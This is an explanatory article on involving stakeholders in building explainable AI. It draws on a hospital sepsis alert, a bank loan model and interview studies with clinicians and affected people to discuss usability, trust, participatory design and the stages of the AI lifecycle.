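# Stakeholder involvement in AI development and the usability of explainable systems

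## What do stakeholder involvement, explainable AI and usability mean?

Stakeholder involvement in AI development means including people who have an interest in an AI system in the process of building it. Explainable AI (XAI) covers systems and methods that give people reasons for a model's outputs or insight into how the model reaches them. The two subjects are connected because explanations are meant for an audience that engineers often know poorly. Researchers who study both together mostly ask whether people can use the resulting system and its explanations well (usability) and whether they are willing to use the system (acceptance).

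### A hospital alert and the people around it

Sepsis is a dysregulated response to infection that damages organs and can kill, and treatment helps more the earlier it starts. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar et al., 2024) describes COMPOSER, a neural network that two UC San Diego Health emergency departments in California began using in December 2022 to predict sepsis. Every hour, the model uses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medicines to calculate a risk score for sepsis within the next four hours. If the score passes a threshold, the nurse who opens that patient's chart sees an alert with the main reasons for the score. The nurse then indicates that no infection is suspected, that treatment is already in progress, or that they will notify a doctor immediately.

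The nurse here is the end user, the person who works with the system's output. The part of the screen that shows the reasons is the explanation interface. Emergency physicians are domain experts because they know the field, whether or not they receive the alert. The patient is an affected person, someone the system helps make decisions about, who may never see it. All of these people are stakeholders, and so are the managers who approve the system, the developers and the regulators. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines usability in a part of its standard ISO 9241, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), which also counts as stakeholders people who merely perceive themselves to be affected.

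Several of these people helped develop the San Diego alert. Starting about six months before launch, the hospital surveyed its nurses about their needs, trained them, and repeatedly revised the alert in response to end users. Physicians reviewed the model's outputs in real time during a "silent mode trial", a test on live patient data, and the developers adjusted the algorithm afterwards. Boussina and colleagues mention no role for patients.

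This work took place at particular stages of the AI lifecycle, which runs from choosing the problem through data, model, interface and testing to deployment and monitoring. Official names for the stages differ slightly. The lifecycle in *Information technology* (2025), a technical specification on explainability from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), starts at "inception" and ends at "retirement", with re-evaluation of the running system in between. For COMPOSER, monitoring includes checking the model's accuracy every two weeks, because a model can lose accuracy as patients or treatments change.

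### Kinds of explanation

In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) say that an explanation must describe the model accurately and be easy for a person to understand. Explanations can take quite different forms. This table shows invented outputs for one imaginary patient. COMPOSER's real alert gives reasons of the first kind.

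| Kind of explanation | Question it answers | Example output |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | How much did each input contribute? | "Raised the score: lactate +0.21, heart rate +0.14, temperature +0.08" |
| Rule | Which conditions led to this result? | "Lactate above 2 and heart rate above 110: high risk" |
| Similar cases | What happened to patients like this one? | "Of the 20 most similar past patients, 13 developed sepsis" |
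| Counterfactual | What would have changed the result? | "With a heart rate of 88 instead of 118, no alert" |
| Certainty | How firm is the prediction? | "Risk 0.78, likely range 0.65 to 0.88" |
| Warning about unusual inputs | Does this patient resemble the data behind the model? | "Indeterminate: too many laboratory values missing" |

Feature importance is easy to misread. It describes how the model calculates its score, so a large contribution from heart rate does not mean that slowing the heart would make the patient safer. Paterakis and colleagues trace the problem to the hand-off, when engineers deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have given a transparent rationale. Decision-makers instead ask how the prediction would change under some feasible intervention, or whether they can trust the data sources. A counterfactual comes closer to answering the question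 about interventions, and it is most useful to someone who can act on it, such as a loan applicant who can pay off a debt. A patient cannot choose to have a lower lactate level, though a doctor might still learn from the counterfactual which reading was decisive.

Some rules are the model itself, as in a simple checklist score. Others are post hoc, meaning that a separate method derives them afterwards to approximate a more complicated model. The two kinds look identical on a screen. Feature importance for a neural network is usually post hoc as well. A post hoc explanation can misdescribe the model even when the model's prediction about the patient is correct.

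COMPOSER has a safeguard against unusual inputs. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a step that compares each patient's data with stored examples of septic and non-septic patients. If the data resemble neither closely enough, the system returns "indeterminate" instead of a prediction. Across more than 6 million prediction windows, this happened in roughly 20% of those from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with it. Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it is "not readily obvious" how a user should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one, so a statistically sound warning can still fail to help a nurse decide what to do.

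A system can also use information about certainty without showing it to the user. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version of the system, in which the hospital alerts nurses directly only when the score exceeds 0.75. Scores between 0.50 and 0.75 often meant false alarms, so in that range a large language model first lists the patient's likely diagnoses. The nurse gets an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model also finds reason to suspect a bacterial infection.

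### Usability, acceptance, trust and reliance

ISO defines usability as the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a particular context. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely they reach the goals, such as whether nurses with the alert correctly identify septic patients and find all of them. Efficiency is how much time, effort or money they use to do so. The San Diego system was designed to send few alerts because constant false alarms wear staff out, and each nurse received about 1.65 per month. Satisfaction is how well the experience of using the system meets people's needs and expectations. Questionnaires such as the ten-item System Usability Scale turn users' judgements into a score.

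Because the definition names users and a context, ISO treats usability as an outcome of use and denies that it is an attribute of the product. The San Diego team's choice of audience makes the point concrete. An emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and may not have the right chart open when an alert fires, while nurses open charts all day. The same alert with the same reasons would probably have been less usable in a doctor's hands. (That was the team's judgement from experience. Nobody tested the alternative.)

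Acceptance is willingness to use a system, which researchers measure by asking people what they intend to do or by recording what they do. San Diego nurses left only about 5.9% of alerts unanswered. This is weak evidence of acceptance, since answering prompts in a hospital record is part of the job. Trust is an attitude, the belief that the system's output deserves confidence. Appropriate reliance is the behaviour of following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

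Users can fully accept and trust a system without distinguishing its good advice from its bad. In earlier tests with emergency patients, at the sensitivity the hospital later adopted, only about 20% of COMPOSER's alarms were correct. A nurse who liked the alert, believed it and passed every one to a doctor would be following a false alarm four times out of five. That may still be sensible where checking takes little effort and a missed case can kill, but it doesn't involve telling good advice from bad. The actual nurses chose to notify a doctor in about 55% of cases, but this figure doesn't show whether they picked the right patients.

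An interview study found that clinicians can trust an AI alert even when its explanation is poor. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia about a prototype that predicts a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. The prototype listed three main factors for each prediction, and the researchers showed two versions of the list, each from a different explanation method. In both cases they presented, the prediction was correct but the lists disagreed. In one case, none of the factors from one method matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm. This mostly didn't trouble the clinicians as long as the alert was accurate. One senior nurse would take a warning seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". Six of the 14 asked to see how certain the prediction was,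 or whether it might be biased.

The clinicians' tolerance is reasonable when the alert is right. But every alert in the exercise was right, and nobody was treating a real patient, so the interviews cannot show how they would respond to a wrong prediction with a persuasive list of reasons. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations increased unwarranted trust in models. Such explanations could improve satisfaction and acceptance while making reliance worse, which is a good reason to measure the three separately.

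### Who decides

Stakeholder involvement can mean anything from a ten-minute interview to an equal vote, so it helps to ask who makes the design decisions in a project. In consultation, stakeholders give information or opinions and the developers decide. In co-design, stakeholders and developers create the options and choose among them together. User-centred design is a repeated cycle of studying users, specifying what they need, designing and testing. The designers normally still make the decisions, although they can't easily ignore a failed test with real users. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) arranges participation on a similar scale, from consulting stakeholders to stakeholders owning the project. It distinguishes co-design from participatory design, an older, openly political tradition that aims to challenge the power of designers and employers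 over the people who must live with a system.

The name of a method does not show how much influence stakeholders have. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposal for assessing AI systems, places surveys and short interviews under "consult", focus groups under "partner", and citizens' juries and participatory co-design under "empower". But a focus group can belong almost anywhere on that scale, depending on how it is used. In *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, researchers held focus groups with healthcare providers about a display that explained a model's predictions of death in a children's intensive care unit, and used the discussions to inform a series of redesigns. That is consultation within a user-centred design cycle, unless the providers also had a say in which redesign was chosen.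 The surveys and revisions in San Diego look much the same.

Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory AI and found that most of the projects consulted people on individual implementation details and left the key decisions to the developers. Critics use the term "pseudo-participation" for processes in which stakeholders only choose from or evaluate options that others have already defined.

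### Where the methods came from

Participatory design grew out of Scandinavian projects of the 1970s in which researchers worked with trade unions, including the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union, to give workers influence over the computers being introduced in their workplaces. The researchers assumed that workers and management had real conflicts of interest that better communication would not resolve. In a later project, Florence, researchers worked with nurses on hospital computing. Abelein, Sharp and Paech (2013) write in *Does Involving Users in Software Development Really Influence System Success?* that the tradition emphasizes democracy and the enhancement of skills. The democratic argument is that workers deserve a say because the system will change their jobs, even if their involvement doesn't improve the software.

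In 1985, John Gould and Clayton Lewis, drawing on work at IBM, had the narrower aim of making products that people could learn and operate. They proposed three principles. Early focus on users and tasks means that designers interview and observe users directly before they design. Empirical measurement means that users try real tasks on simulations or prototypes while designers record data such as learning time, errors and requests for help. Iterative design means fixing the problems that tests reveal and testing again, as often as necessary.

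Gould and Lewis's principles became orthodoxy, but Cockton (2008), in *Revisiting Usability's Three Key Principles*, thinks they got too much credit. Cockton argues that Gould and Lewis generalised after the fact from an IBM voicemail project, and that much of the project's success came from ordinary design skill. Users in testing, for instance, suggested a reminder for messages that still needed action, but basic knowledge of human memory could have led designers to include one from the start. Another of Cockton's objections is more serious for AI. "Early" almost never means first, because a well-developed technology usually exists before anyone studies its users. The COMPOSER model, for example, was in print in 2021, and preparations with the nurses began in 2022.

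Much of this thinking passed into international standards, first ISO 13407 and then its successor, ISO 9241-210. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), the current edition of ISO 9241-210, sets out four activities: understand the context of use, specify the users' requirements, produce design solutions and evaluate them, returning to earlier activities when the results require it. It uses the term "human-centred" rather than "user-centred" to include stakeholders other than users. It also calls for user involvement throughout development, but this can mean participating in design, supplying data or evaluating solutions. A project can therefore follow the standard without letting users decide anything, which would preserve little of the Scandinavian programme.

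### Three effects that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that involving users improved an explainable system could mean any of three things, and each calls for a different comparison.

- **Having an explanation.** Give some nurses the alert with its reasons and others the bare score. Any difference comes from the explanation, whoever designed it.
- **Designing the explanation with users.** Give every nurse an explanation, but let half see one that came out of work with nurses and half see one that engineers wrote alone. The nurses in this test should have had no part in designing either.
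- **Having taken part.** Give the identical alert to nurses who helped to design it and to colleagues who did not. The screen is the same, so a difference must come from the people: those who took part may know the tool better, or feel that it is theirs. Volunteers may also have been keener from the start, which is why a fair test would choose the participants by lot.

ISO's guidance does not distinguish between two of these. It recommends involving users because their knowledge of the work and the setting should lead to a better design, and adds that taking part can "increase user acceptance and commitment". A better design helps everyone who later uses the system, but the commitment comes from taking part, so a hospital that buys the finished product without having been involved can't assume its staff will share it.

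The San Diego results show how hard it is to separate the effects afterwards. Boussina and colleagues studied 6,217 patients with sepsis and found that 9.5% died in hospital after the alert was launched, compared with the 11.4% their statistical model predicted without it. The study was not randomised, and the fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals. The risk score, its displayed reasons, the revisions nurses had asked for and the training were also all introduced together, in departments whose own staff had helped to shape the alert, so even if the whole improvement is real, the prediction alone might account for it.

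## Who has a stake in an explanation, and what does each want to know?

The San Diego nurses saw the main reasons behind one patient's risk score. A developer working on the same model would want to know where it makes errors across thousands of patients, and a patient's family might want to know why nobody acted sooner. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) argue that an explanation should be judged by whether it helps stakeholders achieve goals like these.

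They describe this process as a chain in which an explanation method produces information, the information helps a person understand the system, and that understanding helps the person reach the goal. The setting affects each step, so a list of reasons that helps in a quiet office may be useless on a busy ward. They stress understanding most, and researchers can test it, for example by asking people to predict what the system would do with a new case. The chain also helps researchers locate the problem when an explanation fails. People may have misunderstood the information, or it may have been irrelevant to their problem even though they understood it.

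Langer and colleagues also distinguish between knowing whether a system has a quality and the system actually having it. An explanation might show that a loan model penalises women, but the model will keep doing so until someone changes it. Usability is a partial exception, because knowing more about a system can make it somewhat easier to use, though a badly designed one still needs a redesign.

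The evidence about what each group wants is weaker than the literature suggests. Langer and colleagues drew their list of goals from more than 100 publications, most of which asserted that explanations would help without testing it. They list 13 sources for the claim that explanations can make systems more usable, none of which tested it. For the claim about acceptance, 27 sources did not test it and two had data. Where a publication did not say who held a goal, Langer and colleagues assigned it to a group themselves, mostly by common sense. Their groups are best treated as reasonable guesses about where to start asking stakeholders what they want.

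### Six groups around one loan model

When a bank scores loan applications with a model, the model's developers want to check that it works as intended and make it more accurate. A ranking of inputs by their influence across all applications, along with cases the model got wrong, can reveal that the model relies on something irrelevant or that its training data has a gap. Developers can understand technical output that most other people could not. *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021) points out that someone who knows little about AI may not understand an explanation of a model even if it is accurate.

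Loan officers, the end users, need to decide on the application in front of them and to know when to doubt the score. Reasons for the individual case help them more than a general account of the model, provided they are given in terms loan officers use. IEEE P7001, an engineering standard on transparency, grades what a system offers its end users. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) summarizes level 1 as general information about how the system works, level 3 as answers to "why?" questions about a specific case, and level 4 as answers to "what if?" questions. A higher level isn't necessarily better for an officer who has forty applications to review.

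Unfortunately, Langer and colleagues' scheme has no separate class for domain experts. A senior credit analyst may never use the tool and still be the only person who notices that it treats a long employment history as a bad sign. To notice this, the analyst needs to see the model's general patterns, perhaps as rules, more than the reasons for any one decision.

The managers who bring in the system want staff to accept it and the system to comply with the law. Langer and colleagues list acceptance as a goal of managers and regulators, and usability as a goal of users. So an explanation that persuades loan officers to use the tool serves the manager, but whether it serves the officers depends on how good the tool is. To decide whether to adopt the system, managers need evidence about its overall accuracy, known limits and discrimination, which no explanation of a single score can provide.

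Regulators want systems they can call trustworthy and a way to establish who is responsible for a mistake. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, asks organisations to consider both "process-based" explanations, about how they governed the system through design and deployment, and "outcome-based" ones, about what happened in a particular decision. IEEE P7001 divides oversight roles further, into safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. This division makes practical sense because a certifier needs evidence about the whole system before anyone uses it, while an investigator needs a reliable record of one case after something has gone wrong.

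Applicants are the affected persons, and their main concern in this scheme is fairness. A rejected applicant can learn from a counterfactual what to change, but not whether the bank treated them fairly, because that requires a comparison with other applicants.

### People hold several roles, and they want to talk to someone

IBM based a demonstration on this sort of scheme, with separate screens for a bank customer, a loan officer and a data scientist. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, noticed that most such pairings of groups with explanations were speculative. They interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. The interviews averaged 23 minutes and covered how others had explained the systems to the professionals, what they felt they needed to know to do their jobs properly, and when more knowledge would have helped.

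The groups overlapped. All but two participants had worked in more than one role, and people in different roles sometimes wanted the same thing explained in the same way. Legal and contracting professionals, for instance, may have similar needs because neither group knows much computer science. Hoffman and colleagues therefore prefer to speak of roles, which a person can change during a working day.

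Only about half of the participants expressed an interest in receiving explanations, which surprised the researchers, but the others still wanted to know something about the system. Participants spoke more often about the data than about the model's inner workings. They wanted to know what data the system was trained on, what biases the data had, and whether it matched the situation at hand. Many wanted to try the system on unusual cases to see what it did. Some had to explain the output to somebody else, such as a military commander, and trainers needed to know how the system fails and misleads so that they could teach this to their trainees.

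Many also wanted access to people. One participant had found it helpful to sit next to a developer and ask "a lot of dumb questions", and program managers wanted vendors they could trust. Hoffman and colleagues compiled these wishes in a Stakeholder Playbook for developers, which lists the explanations each role wants, the cautions to observe and the people or information each role needs to reach. They also propose that every delivered system include a way for end users to send questions to its engineers. A better explanation screen would not replace this channel, which would take staff time for as long as the system runs.

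The sample limits how widely these findings apply. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional contacts, 16 of the 18 were men, and all had postgraduate degrees. Four described themselves as end users, though that was not their main job at the time. People like this may be unusually willing to explore a system. The interviews are good evidence that neat stakeholder groups can be misleading, but they tell us little about what a ward nurse or a loan applicant wants from an explanation.

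### What doctors and teachers would do with the information

*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) came closer to ordinary end users by asking nine doctors and five computer science teachers what they would do with an explanation. In interviews averaging 72 minutes, the doctors imagined using an AI recommendation to choose a drug dose, and the teachers imagined using one to place students in courses. Each participant thought aloud while looking at a mock screen. From the transcripts, the researchers catalogued 12 kinds of information and 60 actions, some of which appear here.

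| Information sought | Example | What people would do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs behind the output | A patient's glucose level and age | Compare the output with their own knowledge, consult a colleague |
| Alternative outcomes | The effect of a different test score on a student's placement | Change a decision, request help |
| Trusted outside sources | Practice guidelines, state teaching standards | Check the output, ask for more information |
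| Other users' experiences | Another doctor's reason for rejecting the drug | Understand that choice, notice further options |
| Ways to get help | How soon someone will respond to a reported error | Give feedback, seek support |
| Consequences for others | What a medicine would cost the patient | Judge whether the treatment is affordable |

Explanation methods don't normally produce much of this information. Feature importance covers the first row and counterfactuals the second, but no analysis of a model can show that a pain specialist rejected its last recommendation. One doctor said a specialist's rejection would carry different weight from a third-year resident's. Response times also mattered. Another doctor wanted an answer to a medical question within about 20 minutes, and a teacher said they would lose faith in a system that took a semester to correct an error. As in the Playbook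 interviews, participants wanted a way to reach other people.

Mansi and colleagues also found that participants didn't distinguish between the model, its explanation and the rest of the interface. A developer who hears that "the system" doesn't fit someone's work could easily fix the wrong part.

Two of the results should be interpreted with caution. Participants mentioned trusted outside sources more often than any other kind of information, but the mock screen included a search bar that led to research papers and standards, which may have prompted those answers. The researchers also counted changes of mind as actions, and these "mental state actions" came up 2,190 times, against 270 actions in the outside world and 200 with the system itself. Some are plainly useful, such as thinking of another treatment, but others amount to trusting the system more, which may or may not be deserved.

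### When clinicians care about the reasons

The 14 intensive-care clinicians interviewed by Rahman and colleagues wanted explanations for some decisions but did not need them for others. Six said the need depended on how complex the patient or the decision was. One nurse contrasted giving a patient a bed, which needs little explanation, with diagnosing a pneumonia that might be confused with chronic lung disease. Two thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff.

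Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when clinicians first encounter a tool, and matter less once they have seen it perform well. This is plausible, but the study did not follow anyone over time, so the clinicians were predicting their own habits. Eleven of them had used decision-support tools, none driven by AI, and the other three had used no computer-based tool of this kind.

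Their answers also help explain why two conflicting lists of reasons for the same alert bothered them so little. Twelve of the 14 would treat an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, or would weigh it against everything else they knew about the case. Someone who is going to review the patient anyway can tolerate a doubtful list. Three also pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same clinical decision.

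A clash with their own judgement was more likely to unsettle them. Twelve linked trust to whether the tool agreed with their thinking, and one senior neonatal doctor preferred one method's list because "it fits with my ground truth". Whether that is a good reason depends on the goal, as Langer and colleagues would predict. A medically sensible list may be better for deciding what to check at the bedside, but a list's fit with a doctor's reasoning is a poor guide to whether it describes the model correctly.

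### Fairness criteria from people whom a model might judge

The most detailed evidence here on affected persons comes from a study of credit scoring, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 18 people with no AI training or professional AI experience and showed them a simple model that sorted applicants into good and bad credit, using a well-known German dataset of 1,000 cases with 20 features each. Participants first described fairness in their own words. The researchers then explained eight standard fairness measures and helped each person turn their ideas into criteria that a computer could check, either with a purpose-built tool or by writing code on the spot.

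The participants produced 47 criteria. One of them wanted unskilled workers with good credit to have the same chance of a correct assessment as everyone else with good credit:

P(predicted good | actually good, unskilled) = P(predicted good | actually good, other jobs)

Suppose the model recognises 80% of creditworthy unskilled applicants and 90% of the other creditworthy applicants, a gap of ten percentage points. Each participant also set a threshold for how much unfairness to tolerate, mostly between 0 and 20%. This model would fail under a threshold of 5% and pass under one of 20%.

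Experts usually test for fairness on legally protected characteristics such as gender. Fifteen of the 47 criteria applied a standard measure as it stood, and only two of those concerned a protected characteristic. Another 18 criteria were about the process, meaning which features the model should use and how heavily. Ten of these demanded that the bank leave certain features out altogether, including whether the applicant had a telephone. (Removing a feature doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because other features can carry much of the same information.)

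Fifteen participants began by going through the features the model used, and 13 considered what might happen to other people as well as to themselves. A letter giving the reasons for one rejection would have helped little with either task. To support both, an explanation for affected persons would have to include the full list of features, the weight of each, and results for different groups.

It took about 95 minutes per person with a researcher's help, however, and nobody's loan depended on the result. Twelve participants had previously been approved for a loan. The study shows that people without AI training can set precise criteria with this much support. It doesn't show how many rejected applicants would want to, and the researchers call for larger samples that include marginalised groups.

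### Finding the stakeholders and ranking what they want

A team starting a project has to list the specific people who have a stake in its explanations. In *Personalized Explainability Requirements Analysis Framework for AI-Enabled Systems*, Quah, Chiam and Md Sari offer a procedure, which they tried on a system for predicting heart disease. To assess risk, experts or decision makers first rate the severity and probability of each possible failure from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A score of 10 or more calls for detailed explanations. In the trial, a cardiologist rated misdiagnosis 4 for severity and 3 for probability, giving a score of 12.

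The team then uses a checklist to identify four groups: developers, subject-matter experts, decision makers and affected users. The team asks who verifies the model's accuracy, who approves the system as safe, who will use its output, and who might gain or lose from it. People from each group write down what they want explained, when and why. They rate sample explanations out of 5, and the team revises or drops anything that averages below 4. Finally, the team sorts the remaining requirements into must-have, should-have, could-have and won't-have.

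The procedure shortlists people and ranks their requirements, which is sensible because a low-status stakeholder may have an urgent need. But power still influences the ranking. Quah and colleagues suggest consulting experts and decision makers about priorities, and don't mention affected users at that point. They propose settling conflicts by negotiation or a vote, and a vote favours the group with the most people present.

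The trial also shows how easily a team can fill in the checklist without involving the actual stakeholders. Its four participants included the cardiologist, who played both the subject-matter expert and the physician, and two people with backgrounds in machine learning, predictive analytics and cognitive science, who played the patients. These stand-ins gave counterfactual explanations a perfect 5, but the team didn't ask any real heart patients whether they agreed.

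### Completeness against speed

Suppose a patient dies after nobody acts on a hospital's deterioration alert, and a regulator investigates. The regulator will want the model version, every input, the test results, the known error rates and what the nurse saw on the screen. The nurse on duty needed to know within seconds whom to check and why. Seven of the 14 clinicians in Rahman and colleagues' study asked for explanations that were simple, short and optional. Nurses will stop reading the alert if it includes everything the regulator wants, but if the hospital keeps a record of only the three reasons shown to the nurse, the investigator may be unable to tell whether the model, the data or the staff were at fault.

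The usual compromise is to show the short version, offer more on request and store the rest. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) go further in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, proposing one maintained record of a model's behaviour from which each stakeholder draws a suitable explanation. Their example is a model that predicts whether abalone, a kind of edible sea snail, are old enough to harvest. Developers ask which measurements matter overall, farm staff ask why a particular batch isn't ready, and auditors ask whether the model treats different populations consistently over time. All the answers come from a single set of readable rules. The rules must match the model on every recorded case, and an algorithm revises them whenever a new case contradicts them. This approach should also prevent the kind of disagreement that Rahman and colleagues showed their clinicians.

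So far Müller and colleagues have built this for one neural network working on tabular data. They assume that the model never changes, but a hospital may need to retrain its own. The rules also come with no guarantee for cases not yet in the record, which include every new patient. Even when the record is complete and accurate, someone still has to choose which three reasons the nurse sees, and a bad choice could mislead the nurse.

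A designer can put a complete explanation and a quick one on different screens, but some conflicts can't be resolved that way. Langer and colleagues mention job applicants who ask why they scored badly on a selection test. A full answer might teach later applicants to game the test, so the employer has a reason to withhold it. Langer and colleagues leave such cases to context and to moral and legal judgement, so someone other than the interface designer has to decide whose goal takes priority.

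## At which stages are people involved, and what can they still change?

By the time an interface designer runs into a conflict like the one over the selection test, the employer has usually made most of the decisions that could have prevented it. The employer has decided to score applicants, chosen the data, and built or bought a model. It can still reverse any of these decisions, but reversing them gets harder as more work depends on them.

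The table follows an imaginary hospital that wants a sepsis alert like the one in San Diego.

| Decision | What stakeholders might contribute | What a later change of mind costs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build | Nurses report that slow laboratory results delay treatment more than late suspicion does | The whole project |
| What to predict | Doctors say how many hours of warning they could use | New labels, new training and new tests |
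| Which variables and labels | Nurses know which readings staff enter hours late | Usually retraining |
| Which model | Doctors say how much accuracy they would give up for readable rules | A new model and mostly new explanations |
| Which explanation | Nurses try out drafts of the alert | A new screen, if the model can supply the information |
| Which threshold | Nurses say how many false alarms they can check | A changed setting and a fresh test |
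| What to fix after release | Anyone who uses the alert or suffers from its errors reports problems | Whatever it costs to reopen the decision that caused the problem |

### Whether to build, and what to predict

Researchers publish an estimated 10,000 new clinical prediction models a year, and few reach routine care. In *From bedside to bench*, Si, Collins and colleagues (2026) say this is partly because researchers start with whatever data is available. They want researchers to settle several things before looking for suitable data and modelling: the problem, the tool's place in the patient's care, who will use it and where, what those users should do in response and how soon, and who will govern and pay for it.

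At this stage stakeholders can say whether anyone could act on the prediction. QRISK3, a tool in UK primary care, estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and doctors have proven ways to lower that risk. An accurate model of who will develop psychosis would do less for prevention, because effective preventive treatments are scarce, though it might still help with planning care. A psychiatrist could tell the developers this before they write any code, and could also warn them that clinics do not routinely scan patients' brains, so a model that needs scans will mainly serve researchers. Si and colleagues also recommend reviewing existing tools at this point, since adopting or adapting one may make a new model unnecessary.

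Si and colleagues think consultation alone can look tokenistic, but they concede that genuine co-production, in which stakeholders share ownership of the project, is rare and takes a lot of resources. Their choice of stakeholders depends on the tool. PsyMetRiC estimates the risk of heart and metabolic disease in people with psychotic disorders, and because doctors and patients discuss its results together, patients and carers had to be close collaborators. For a hospital sepsis alert, Si and colleagues would give priority early on to clinicians, informatics staff and governance leads. That is reasonable when designing the alert but harder to defend when deciding how many missed cases to tolerate, since patients bear the consequences.

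*Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving affected people much more power at the start. Its lifecycle has five phases, from "co-framing" to "co-maintenance", in which citizens, domain experts and technologists decide jointly and communities hold a veto. The proposal responds to the paper's finding that most participatory AI projects involve people briefly or in a single phase, while experts keep control of the problem definition and of what happens after deployment. It is based on the literature and on four workshops in Montréal with 20 researchers, practitioners and civil-society advocates, not on a completed project. One workshop participant said monthly meetings would last only if the budget covered childcare and travel.

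### Variables, labels and thresholds

A domain expert can spot an error in the data that looks like a genuine pattern to a developer. *Who needs to know what, when?* (Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) recalls a well-known model of pneumonia patients that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk. Asthmatic patients in the hospital's records did do better, but only because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat would have given asthmatics low priority. An experienced doctor would recognise the mistake at once if someone showed them the pattern. In this case an explanation is most useful during development, because redesigning the interface afterwards could not repair the model.

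Domain experts can also influence whether an explanation will make sense later. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 30 people who worked on text-analysis projects at a large technology company, where clients often arrived after a base model already existed. One data scientist said clients ask whether the feature in an explanation is something they can change. A product manager described the trouble with compound variables, which developers make by merging several inputs. A model may use such a variable happily, but it corresponds to nothing in the client's business. Experts in the field can say which inputs belong together, and they need to say it before training. (The researchers interviewed no clients or end users, so these are the developers' accounts of what clients want.)

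People can change the alert threshold much later, because moving it doesn't require retraining the model. Suppose 50 of 1,000 emergency patients have sepsis. At a low threshold, the system sends 200 alerts and catches 45 of the 50. At a higher one, it sends 80 alerts and catches 36. The higher threshold spares the nurses 111 false alarms but misses nine more patients. Developers can calculate those numbers, but choosing the better threshold also requires nurses' knowledge of how long a check takes and doctors' knowledge of what a delay does to a patient. The choice also depends on how much weight a missed case deserves, and patients have a fair claim to be heard on that.

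### Six activities for building an explainable system

Chazette, Klünder and colleagues (2022), in *How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?*, looked for the steps that a software team should add if it wants its system to explain itself. They reviewed 79 papers, found none that called for an entirely new way of building software, and grouped the recommended practices into six activities:

1. Vision definition. The team agrees on what the system is for and asks whether explanations would add anything, since they can cost more than they are worth.
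2. Stakeholder analysis. The team finds out who needs explanations, about what, and at which point in their work.
3. Back-end analysis. Developers examine the algorithm to see which explanations it can support. They check whether people can follow the model directly or will need a post hoc method, and whether the explanation should cover the whole model or single predictions.
4. Trade-off analysis. The team considers how explanations will affect other qualities of the system. They may make it easier to use, or bury the user in information.
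5. Explainability design. Designers choose the wording, timing and form of the explanations and try them out in prototypes.
6. Evaluation. Users test the result. The team compares their idea of how the system works with the designers' own description of how people should understand it, and looks into any differences.

A team can repeat these activities as often as necessary. End users have an obvious role in most of them, but Chazette and colleagues recommend workshops, brainstorming and interviews with team members for the back-end and trade-off analyses. This is a weakness, because developers can rule out whole kinds of explanation during those two analyses. If the team commits to a neural network and the nurses later ask for exact rules, the nurses will get an approximation, however clearly they comment on the prototypes. A team could avoid this by showing a few nurses two rough versions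 during the trade-off analysis, perhaps an accurate network with approximate explanations and a slightly less accurate model with exact ones.

Chazette and colleagues then interviewed 19 practitioners from seven companies, who generally supported the activities. Sixteen suggested simple prototypes such as paper mock-ups, 14 suggested interviews to find out what users need, and 13 suggested usability tests. Their agreement with the literature is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had given them a list of practices that included those from the literature. The practitioners were also planning for a fictitious maker of self-driving cars, since few teams had experience building explainable systems. The six activities cover requirements, design and testing, which leaves data collection and maintenance without equivalent guidance.

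### What clinicians have been able to change

Health care shows most clearly how far involvement reaches in practice. For *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2026) screened 4,318 records published from 2012 to February 2026 and kept 37 studies in which clinical staff helped to develop, pilot, introduce or evaluate an AI tool. Only eight used the terms co-design, co-creation or participatory design. Most of the others described their work as user-centred or iterative, and the review deliberately included projects that had merely consulted clinicians. Several studies involved staff mainly through interviews, focus groups or usability tests.

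Physicians took part most often. Rambach and colleagues cite at least 27 studies that involved them, 16 that involved nurses and five that involved therapists. Some projects also included pharmacists, managers, patients or carers, but participants mostly came from the tool's intended user groups, and people it would affect indirectly were seldom involved. Involving too few nurses can affect the model as well as the interface. Nurses notice small changes in a patient's behaviour over a shift, and hospital records often have no structured field for these observations. A model trained on those records will lack them too, and a team without nurses may never find out.

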